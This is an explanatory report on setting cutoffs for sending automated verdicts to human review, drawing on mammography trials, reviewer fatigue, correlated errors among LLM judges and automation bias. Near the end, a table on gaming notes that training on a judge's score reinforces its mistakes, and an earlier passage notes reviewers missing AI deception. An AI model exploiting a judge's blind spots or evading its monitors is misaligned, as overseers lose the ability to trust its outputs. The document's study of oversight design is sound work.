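Women who attend screening disagree about whether a person must see every exam. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, some women took human control to mean this, while others thought that people keep control by spending their time on the difficult exams. If a screening program split the work by how certain the AI was, the AI alone would make 19% of the decisions to recall a woman, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Most women, however, want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

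### How the programs chose their cutoffs

MASAI and PRAIM both set their cutoffs by workload. MASAI's AI was calibrated to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of exams, and PRAIM's to tag 60% as normal and prepare alerts on 1.5%. In practice, only 7.2% of MASAI's exams scored 10, and PRAIM's AI tagged 56.7% as normal. Scores can shift from one set of machines or patients to another, so a cutoff fixed in advance doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of work. More importantly, a workload target doesn't limit how many cancers fall below the cutoff. That was acceptable in these two studies because a person read every exam.

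Leibig and colleagues set their cutoffs by accuracy. They tuned the lower one so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of women without cancer scored below it. This is the two-graph method from medical testing, with slightly stricter limits. Bernstein and colleagues' cutoff of 0.20 also comes from an accuracy measure, the Youden index. There are 131 women without cancer for each woman who has it, so using the index means counting a missed cancer as only as bad as 131 unnecessary readings.

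The cutoff of 0.05 was set so that missed cancers would not increase overall. An American simulation in Sossavi and colleagues' review used a stricter rule, setting the cutoff at the lowest score of any cancer that radiologists had found in a separate set of exams. The AI then cleared 19% of new exams, and the program found 172 cancers instead of 173.

A rule against any increase in misses still leaves regulators to weigh missed cancers against radiologists' workload. Bernstein and colleagues mention such a rule as one option for regulators. Separately, they object to an earlier method because it needs a relative value for each outcome, which can be hard to justify. If radiologists really did find 30% of the cancers they used to miss, the program would have about 32 fewer misses than before with a cutoff of 0.03, and about 9 fewer with 0.05. Both cutoffs would satisfy the rule, but 0.05 would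 miss 23 more cancers than 0.03 in order to save 17,000 readings, or about 750 readings per additional missed cancer.

Other choices imply very different views of how many readings are worth doing to find one more cancer. Moving the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.20 saves about 400 readings for each additional missed cancer that radiologists would have caught. MASAI kept one radiologist on exams where finding a cancer took 5,000 readings, and PRAIM kept two where it took 15,500. Some of this difference reflects the law and the need for evidence rather than a judgment about how many readings are worthwhile. A program that plans to stop reading low-score exams can still calculate the number of readings per cancer found for exams just below its proposed cutoff, and ask whether it would refuse to do that many to find one more cancer.

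## Matching the threshold to what reviewers can handle

The cost formulas treat the price of a review and the reviewers' error rates as fixed. In practice, both depend on how many and which cases the judge escalates. A wider gray zone can cause three problems.

| Problem | What happens | How the best gray zone changes | Does hiring help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queues | Cases wait, so each extra review costs more | Narrower while the backlog is long | Yes |
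| Fatigue | Reviewers become less accurate the longer they work | Narrower late in a long session | Yes |
| Rarity | Reviewers miss more faults because they seldom see one | Fewer low-scoring cases | No |

Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue and each reviewer's working day, but faults remain just as rare among the cases each reviewer sees.

### What 1,200 extra reviews do to the first 500

With 500 reviews a day, the chatbot company can check every answer scored 0.10. Another 1,200 reviews a day, of answers scored 0.02, would save 0.11 each, or 132 in total. This assumes that reviewers still miss 20% of faulty answers when they have more than three times as much to read.

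Suppose the longer queue raises the miss rate to 25%. The 1,700 answers include 74 faulty ones, so reviewers miss 3.7 more of them a day, at a cost of 370. The company is then 238 a day worse off than with 500 reviews. Of the 370, 250 comes from the answers scored 0.10, which people were already reviewing. A rise of 1.8 percentage points in the miss rate would be enough to cancel the gain from the longer queue.

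Putting the new miss rate into the formulas wouldn't reveal the mistake. At 25%, reviewing an answer scored 0.02 costs 1.99 and passing it costs 2.00, so review still has the lower cost. The formulas calculate the cost of one answer at a time and leave out the effect of each extra review on the quality of the others. The company has to compare the total daily cost of the two zones, using the miss rate it measures under each.

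### Do reviewers get worse during a session?

In the 1940s, the psychologist N. H. Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They began to miss more of these double jumps after half an hour. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement and have since found it in many laboratory tasks.

CO-OPS, a randomized trial in English breast screening, tested for a similar decline in real work. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) reasoned that two people who read a batch of mammograms in the same order would be tired for the same women. If the second person read the batch in reverse, the two would be at their best for different women and might find more cancers together. The trial covered 46 screening centers and 360 readers, and randomly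 assigned each batch, typically of about 35 women, to one of the two orders.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers found | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The researchers designed the trial to detect an increase of 0.05 percentage points in cancers found, or one more per 2,000 women. The margin of error ran from a decrease of 0.02 points to an increase of 0.04, so a benefit as large as 0.05 points is unlikely.

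Reversing the order could have failed for other reasons, so this result alone doesn't show that readers stay alert. But the trial also recorded each reader's decisions in sequence. Readers were as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first, while the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to develop fully. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore used the same data to study longer sessions. They joined batches that a reader had worked through without a 20-minute break, and counted cancers diagnosed up to three years after screening, which the first analysis couldn't include. Sensitivity didn't change over 200 women, which is more than two hours of work for most readers. The recall rate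 fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

Readers in this study chose when to stop, and some may have taken a break because they felt tired. The pattern was the same in sessions of every length, but that doesn't show what would happen if a manager made people continue.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the 2024 paper discusses, did find that the number of cancers detected fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. The study had no data on missed cancers, and radiologists may have changed the order of difficult cases.

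The laboratory and clinical results probably differ partly because Mackworth's signal lasted a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. A chatbot's answer also stays on the screen, so the screening studies are a better guide for the company than the clock experiment. But they may not apply to reviewers with hourly quotas and fixed breaks. In a study of airport baggage screeners, detection declined over time only when the bags came quickly.

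Very long days look more harmful. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 2.9 million examinations in which major discrepancies between readings were more common with longer shifts and heavier workloads. In a smaller study of trainees working more than ten hours in a row, the rate of major discrepancies was 2% in the last two hours and 1% before that. Both studies are observational, and cases that arrive late in a shift may differ from earlier ones.

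The company therefore has little reason to narrow its gray zone after the first half hour, but it should avoid very long shifts. But even a modest change in accuracy could matter. If reading 1,700 answers affected its reviewers as much as reading 100 cases affected the Norwegian radiologists, their miss rate would rise from 20% to 24%, and the share of sound answers they fail would drop from 5% to about 4%. The net cost would be about 142 a day, slightly more than the 132 the extra reviews save. If the reviewers instead followed the English pattern, with fewer false alarms and no increase in misses, the extra reviews would save more than 132.

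### Deferral that allows for fatigue

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that considers how much a reviewer has already done before sending another case. It assumes that a reviewer's accuracy first rises and then falls. If n is the number of cases the reviewer has had so far, accuracy up to the peak is

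start + (peak − start) × (n / n at the peak)²,

and after the peak it is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp[k × (n − n at the midpoint)]),

where k sets how steeply accuracy falls. One of the paper's example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls toward 70%. In a session of 200 cases, this reviewer would peak after 10 cases and be halfway down after 75.

FALCON bases each decision on the case and the reviewer's workload so far. Only escalated cases add to the workload, by one each. Training rewards correct final verdicts and penalizes the system if the share of cases sent to people is outside a set budget, such as 55% to 65%. FALCON can therefore learn to escalate the cases where a person helps most, and to settle some cases automatically late in a session that it would have escalated earlier.

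On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage. But its reviewers were simulated, with right and wrong answers picked at random using probabilities from the curve. The simulated reviewers didn't recover during a session, and were no more likely to get a hard case wrong than an easy one.

The results show that accounting for fatigue can help a system when fatigue follows the assumed curve. The English readers' sensitivity didn't follow such a curve over 200 mammograms. A system trained on the curve would have taken cases away from them while they were still finding cancers as well as they had at the start.

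The company would need to measure its own reviewers' curve before using this approach. If their miss rate rose from 20% to 30% late in the day, the formulas would narrow the gray zone from 0.019–0.288 to 0.021–0.215. Answers scored 0.02 would no longer go to review, but those scored 0.10 still would.

### Faults that reviewers seldom see

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) hid 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed a known cancer, in the routine work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They added the mammograms slowly over nine months, so that cancers made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. No radiologist reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, knowing that they were in a study.

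The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work but 12% in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, and at least one found each of the other 8. The laboratory session lasted about three hours, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the higher miss rate in routine work.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because no patient's care depended on the laboratory readings. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less motivated in the laboratory. The sample is also small, with 50 cancers each read once in routine work, so the true miss rate there could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

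The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in routine work, flagging 20% of the cancer-free cases compared with 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be chance. Being more reluctant to flag cases can make sense when faults are very rare. At the chatbot company's prices, missing 18 more of every 100 faulty answers costs 1,800, while wrongly failing 7 fewer of every 100 sound answers saves 70. Being more reluctant therefore saves money only if there are more than about 26 sound answers for each faulty one. There are only 9 among the answers scored 0.10, and only 22 if the company adds those scored 0.02.

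Adding the answers scored 0.02 to the queue cuts its share of faulty answers from 10% to 4.4%. Evans and colleagues compared only rates of 1% and 50%, so we can't tell from their results how much this would raise the miss rate. The company could put the two groups in separate batches, which would keep the share of faulty answers at 10% in the batch where review is most valuable. In the other batch, only one answer in 50 would be faulty, and reviewing it would lose money if reviewers missed more than 25.5% of the faults.

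Removing easy cases should have the opposite effect, which may partly explain why recalls rose in the Spanish trial where AI cleared most of the mammograms.

### When the price of a review rises with the queue

If the judge escalates 1,700 answers a day and reviewers can read only 1,500, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After 20 days, the backlog is 4,000 answers, and reviewers take nearly three days to reach a new one. This delay is a drawback even when a late review is as accurate as a prompt one.

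Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, included this cost in a model of an AI system that shares work with human experts. The system pays for each escalation, for every case that waits during each time step, and for each wrong answer it gives alone. It should escalate when

chance of a wrong answer × cost of an error > cost of a review + extra waiting cost the case will cause.

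The last term depends on how many cases are already waiting, so the threshold changes with that number. Once the queue is full, the system has to decide every new case itself.

Suppose the chatbot company has received its last answer of the day and its reviewers finish one answer per time step. Keeping one answer waiting for one step costs a thousandth as much as a review. If b answers are waiting, adding another raises the waiting cost by 0.001 × (b + 1). Reviewing an answer scored 0.02 saves only 0.11, so it is worth escalating only while fewer than about 110 answers are waiting. For an answer scored 0.10, which saves 5.55, the limit is about 5,500. Earlier in the day both limits would be lower, because a longer queue would also delay answers that haven't arrived yet.

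The system also has to learn how accurate the AI is at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from escalated cases that an expert has reviewed. If the AI does well on the first few cases at some level by luck, the system may stop escalating similar cases and never get the reviews that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues' method avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which rises only as reviews accumulate.

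They tested the method on math and medical questions answered by Qwen models. On the medical questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when experts finished each case before the next arrived, but it made a large difference when they couldn't keep up. Their model assumes the experts are always right, so it covers queues but not fatigue or rarity.

### How Texas sized its gray zone

Texas redesigned its school tests in 2023, and the new tests have six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that automated scoring would save the state $15 million to $20 million a year on human scorers. According to The Austin Chronicle, education commissioner Mike Morath argued that combining machines and people would keep scoring within budget. The Chronicle reports a net saving of about $9.8 million from 2023 to 2024.

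The Texas Education Agency requires people to score at least 25% of the responses in each grade and subject. The table breaks down the 28% that people scored in spring 2024.

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual response | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The low-confidence share is well above the intended tenth because the agency used two versions of its scoring engine. It started with one trained on earlier tests, then retrained it on the new responses while scoring was under way. A person scored any response that fell in the lowest tenth for confidence under either version. The total also varied by question, from 23.6% for one essay to 37.5% for another.

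The Texas Education Agency has considered using only the retrained version to choose low-confidence responses. It says it could then keep the human share at 25% by raising the confidence cutoff or enlarging the random sample. Both would provide the same amount of human scoring, but raising the cutoff would probably correct more scores, because the engine agreed with people much less often on low-confidence responses than on random ones. A larger random sample would give the agency a better measure of how well the engine is doing overall.

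Some of the scores that the engine settles are later challenged. Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026) reports a rise in requests for people to rescore reading answers. The state received 64,489 in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier and 2,758 in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes the Texas Tribune's figures. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores, of which the computer had originally assigned 58% and people 42%.

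People score only about a quarter of responses, but their scores made up a disproportionate share of those that rose after a challenge. This doesn't show that the engine is more accurate, because people score many of the hardest responses and schools chose which scores to challenge.

### Ranking, caps and seeded faults

When reviewers can't read everything, they should start with the answers scored 0.10, where a review saves the most. A queue sorted by the judge's uncertainty would instead start with the 60 answers scored 0.60, then the 200 scored 0.30. At the company's prices, reviewing those 260 answers would cost 622 a day more than failing them automatically.

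The company can also cap how many cases each person reviews in a day. Nothing in the English data supports interrupting a reviewer before 200 cases, provided people can choose their own breaks. With a cap of 200 a day, 500 reviews require three people and 1,700 require nine. A cap in hours may work better, because a long answer can take more time to read than a mammogram. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, the fraud-detection study mentioned earlier, sets a separate limit for each reviewer and assigns cases using estimates of each person's errors.

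Once every reviewer has reached the cap, the judge has to settle the remaining cases, so the company should choose its default verdicts in advance. At its prices, answers scored 0.02 should pass and those scored 0.10 should fail.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely hide known cases among real ones to check how many cancers their radiologists miss. The chatbot company could do the same with answers it knows are faulty, as long as they look like ordinary work and never reach users. At 25 a day, it would have 250 after ten days, enough to estimate a 20% miss rate to within about 5 percentage points.

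Seeding also makes faults less rare. To raise the share of faulty answers among the 1,700 back to 10%, the company would have to add about 107 known faulty answers a day. Reviewing them would use up 107 of the 132 reviews that the wider zone saves. Starting each session with a short run of mostly faulty answers might take fewer reviews. Evans and colleagues note that a similar warm-up has changed how people search in laboratory experiments, but they didn't test it in a clinic.

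Seeded answers can reveal a large increase in the miss rate, but not the 1.8-point rise that would cancel the benefit of the wider zone. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 8,000 seeded answers under each zone. Since the extra 1,200 reviews would save only 132 a day even if reviewers stayed as accurate, the company should keep to 500.

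## Errors that the judge and the reviewer share

Suppose the judge misses 20% of faulty answers, and a reviewer who reads the same answers also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faulty answers get past both. If they miss exactly the same answers, 20% get past both and the reviewer has added nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. With r at 0.39, both miss 10% of faulty answers, two and a half times as many as if their misses were unrelated.

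### Effective votes

Correlation also limits what a panel of judges can add. If k judges make unrelated errors, averaging their verdicts divides the variance of the error by k. If every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. The panel is then only as informative as a smaller number of independent judges, called its effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

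*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people, whose majority view counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel had

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes.

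Adding more judges would hardly help. With this correlation, even an enormous panel would have no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct. If their errors had been independent, about 99.99% would have been correct. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number with independent errors is less than one. The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

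Rewording the prompt barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers, so using judges from several companies gives less protection against shared errors than it seems to.

People did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three sets of sentences. This estimate comes from drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, rather than following ten people. It may also overstate how well people did, because their majority view defined the correct answer.

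### More accurate judges can share more errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the measurement in September with ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Each judge chose the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.206, which gives 3.51 effective votes.

They also tested six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Those three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table compares several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

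| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, so a team shouldn't choose a panel by its number of effective votes alone. The number does help a team judge how much extra confidence to take from agreement. For example, three matching verdicts from GPT, Claude and Grok give little more evidence than one verdict.

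The average correlation can also miss a small group of judges that fail together. When Hossain and colleagues altered the correct answers to imitate this, the estimated number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the panel's majority verdicts became less reliable.

### Unanimous verdicts still need checking

A company could let a panel of automated judges decide the cases on which it is unanimous and send the rest to people. In the nine-judge study, this rule would have escalated 68% of the cases, and 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts would still have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, in which the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

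Other models would also be a poor check on JEV, the commercial judge from earlier sections. Li and colleagues found that JEV was right on 99.8% of the items that 13 other language models all got right, so it seldom makes a mistake that none of them make. Li and colleagues also cite Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that three cheap judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) offers a counterexample from an easier task. It used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as a color or a material. The average correlation between them was 0.36, which made the 21 votes equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. But when an expert checked 100 cases on which all 21 had agreed, no verdict needed changing, though a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to 3%.

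Whether a panel's unanimous verdicts are reliable enough to skip human review depends on the task and can't be inferred from the number of judges. Agreement is weak grounds for skipping review until people have checked a sample of the panel's unanimous verdicts on the same kind of work.

### Cases that are hard for people too

A human reviewer will share fewer errors with the judge than another model would, but some cases are hard for both. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on 8.9% of questions, so the majority was right on fewer than three in ten of the questions the model got wrong, compared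 with half of all questions. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the model's errors and the majority's.

Sending people the questions on which the model was least confident raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, though experts might have raised it more. The model's errors overlapped less with people's in two of the deception tests, where people tended to notice social manipulation and the model technical threats. But the model's confidence on deception predicted its errors no better than chance, so no confidence cutoff could have picked the right cases to send to people.

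Human review helped more in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of the human reviewers was right 80.6% of the time. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people were right on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

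Judges and people can also share a bias. The nine-judge panel was biased toward "contradiction", which made up about half of its verdicts when all nine judges were wrong but was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. Li and colleagues showed that elaborate writing makes JEV confident in wrong answers. If the chatbot company's reviewers also trust polished text, they will pass many of the same faulty answers. Li and colleagues tested only automated judges, so the company would have to try the rewritten answers on its own reviewers to find out whether they share this bias.

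### Reviewers who see a wrong verdict

Showing reviewers the judge's verdict can make them repeat errors they would have avoided alone. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

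| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences may overstate the harm. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers didn't measure how well the same radiologists did without AI, so part of each difference may be the benefit of correct suggestions.

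*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a newer British experiment, makes that comparison. Ten screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with commercial AI. On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. If anything, remembering the cases should have helped them the second time. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images when they had the AI.

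False marks did no such damage, and the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise setting AI thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers without adding marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds when there were four or more marks and 25 seconds when there were none.

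False AI findings may mislead less experienced readers more easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, some scans had a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans normal without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% normal with and without AI.

Reviewers who record a verdict before seeing the AI's can still adopt its errors if they are allowed to change their answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI system's ratings. Six radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct rating to match it in 33.9% of cases. Adding heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI cut both figures to about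 17%, though the radiologists had already seen the cases twice by then.

A stronger model that reviews escalated cases may need the same protection. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that seeing earlier scores makes a model judge less independent, so a team should leave the first judge's verdict out of the reviewing model's prompt.

### What shared misses do to the gray zone

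The chatbot company assumes that its reviewers miss 20% of faulty answers, whatever the judge's score. Suppose they actually miss half of the faulty answers that the judge scores low. This is plausible, since the British readers missed 29% of the AI's unmarked cancers when reading alone and 61% with AI. The lower cutoff then becomes

(1 + 0.05 × 10) / (0.5 × 100 + 0.05 × 10) = 1.5 / 50.5 = 0.030,

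up from about 0.019. Reviewing an answer scored 0.02 now costs 2.49 on average, while passing it costs 2.00. The 1,200 daily reviews of these answers would lose 588 a day instead of saving 132. Reviewing the answers scored 0.10 would still pay, but each review would save 2.55 instead of 5.55.

Widening the escalation zone to make up for faults that reviewers miss would send reviewers the 8,000 answers scored 0.002, which contain 16 faults. At the same miss rate, they would find 8 of these faults and reject about 400 sound answers.

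The company would do better to add a different kind of check to the answers that reviewers already see. If reviewers miss half of the 50 faulty answers scored 0.10, 25 reach users each day. A check that caught half of those without rejecting sound answers would prevent harm equal to the cost of 1,250 reviews. The company could spend up to two and a half times the price of a review on checking each of the 500 answers and break even.

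### Measuring the overlap

To measure how often the judge and reviewers miss the same errors, the company needs faulty answers that it can identify without relying on the judge or its usual reviewers. These answers could come from user complaints, specialists with reference works, or random checks of accepted answers. The company can also insert errors into sound answers. It then records the judge's scores and mixes the answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, with the scores hidden.

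Suppose it collects 200 faulty answers, with these results:

| | Judge scored it low | Judge scored it high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer missed it | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Reviewer caught it | 25 | 135 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Reviewers missed 20% overall, as the company had assumed, but 50% of the answers that the judge scored low. If the misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 10 answers instead of 25. The correlation is

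(0.125 − 0.25 × 0.20) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.43.

The 50% rate is more useful than the correlation for setting the lower cutoff because it goes directly into the cost formula. With 50 low-scoring answers, the true rate could be between about 36% and 64%. Even 36% is too high for reviews at 0.02 to be worthwhile.

Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to estimate how judges' errors overlap, and the estimate for nine judges became stable at about 200. Those tasks had many errors to count, but a random sample of 200 chatbot answers would contain only four or five faulty ones, so the company has to look for faulty answers deliberately.

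The people who label these answers need better information than ordinary reviewers have. If they have the same blind spot as the judge and the reviewer, they will label the jointly missed answers as sound, and the table won't show the overlap. Random labeling mistakes matter much less. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their labels at random, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

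### Making the human check different

Blind review removes the dependence that comes from seeing the judge's verdict. The company can hide the judge's score and explanation until the reviewer has decided, just as some screening programs hide one human reader's decision from the other. If it shows them afterwards, it should keep the reviewer's first verdict on record and send any change from "fail" to "pass" to a third reviewer. The PRAIM alerts have a similar safeguard. They appear only after a reader's "normal" verdict, so a wrong alert can cause a needless recall but can't lead the reader to drop a correct one.

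Blind review doesn't help reviewers catch faults that are hard to see in the text itself. To catch those, they need evidence that the judge didn't have or didn't use. Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of assistance on the sentences where their AI was least confident. Showing people the AI's labels, explanations and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong, and raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

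As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pointed toward a verdict became harmful. The AI had also chosen the evidence, so reviewers could miss the same sources it had missed. Reviewers should therefore be able to run their own searches.

Alex Moehring, an economist who studies how people use AI predictions, says in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. He suggests that developers could train an AI system to concentrate on information that people aren't already using.

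Reviewers can also answer a different question from the judge. When the judge assesses whether an answer about a medicine contains a harmful error, the reviewer could look up the maximum dose and write it down before reading the answer, so that a confident style can't influence that number.

Xu and colleagues tested a version of this in which the model split each question into parts and people answered the parts where it had low confidence. On the low-confidence questions, accuracy rose by 25 points for long documents and 10 points for factual searches, didn't change for deception, and fell by 41.7 points for graduate-level science. The samples were small, averaging about 15 questions per data set.

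The failure on deception happened because the model based the reviewers' questions on the topic of the conversation. When a suspicious conversation was about gardening, the questions were about gardening, and reviewers never had to say whether the AI was behaving deceptively. The company should therefore write the questions itself, starting from the harm it wants to prevent.

### The case for showing the verdict

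Hiding the verdict also deprives the reviewer of useful information. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports a study led by Jessie Gommers in which AI support made radiologists more accurate, and they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Gommers told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that the risk from wrong suggestions is relatively low because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists. Readers who saw the AI's scores in the MASAI trial also found more cancers.

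These results are compatible with the British experiment, because the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in that experiment. Suppose that when the AI misses a cancer and shows no mark, readers' sensitivity to it falls by 32 points, as it did there. If the AI marks 90% of all cancers, showing its marks raises overall sensitivity as long as readers' sensitivity to the marked cancers rises by at least 3.6 points. If the AI marks only half, that sensitivity would have to rise by 32 points.

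Showing verdicts is an especially bad idea in the chatbot company's gray zone, because every score in its cheapest zone, from 0.019 to 0.288, is below 0.5. If the screen showed the more likely verdict, it would show "no fault" for all 74 faulty answers that reviewers see each day. The company could instead tell reviewers that an answer scored 0.10 is more than four times as likely as average to have a fault, which is also true but less reassuring.

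Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, make a stronger case for showing reviewers the AI's prediction. In their online fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to let AI settle the cases it was confident about and give people the rest along with its prediction. People tended to give the prediction too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. But showing them the prediction was only negligibly better than giving them the uncertain cases without it.

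Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A score of 0.02 is a confident prediction that an answer is sound, even though the score falls in the gray zone at the company's prices. Hiding such scores from reviewers probably does little harm and avoids this loss of effort.

Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance when people saw the model's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. Human accuracy rose overall. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly, but only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong.

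The company can test whether seeing the judge's verdict makes its own reviewers miss more faults by showing the verdict on a random half of its known faulty answers and hiding it on the other half. With about 300 answers in each half, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%. It should repeat the test on sound answers, because a verdict that makes reviewers miss more faults may also stop them from rejecting good work.

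## How thresholds get gamed, and what limits it

The calculations so far assume that nobody shapes cases to fit the cutoffs. That assumption can fail once someone gains from a case landing on a particular side of a cutoff.

| Who | What they want | How they get it | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose work is judged | Approval without a review | They adjust the work until it falls on the right side of the cutoff | Too many cases just past the cutoff |
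| Developers who train a model on the judge's score | A better model | Training reinforces whatever the judge scores well, including its mistakes | The judge's score rises but a separate measure of quality doesn't |
| Reviewers | A good result for the person judged, or less work | They settle borderline cases in one direction | Decisions that differ from those of a blind second reviewer |
| The organization | Fewer reviews or a lower reported error rate | It moves a cutoff or picks convenient test cases | Error rate and coverage that fall together, or changes just before a deadline |

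The developers usually don't intend to game anything, which makes theirs the hardest case to notice.

### Exams just below the pass mark

High school students in New York State take the Regents Examinations to graduate. In the 2000s, teachers at each student's own school graded the exams, and a standard diploma required 65 points out of 100 in five core subjects. If a math or science exam scored between 60 and 64, state rules required the school to score it again, with different teachers rating the written answers. The exams therefore had a gray zone with human review, but only on the failing side.

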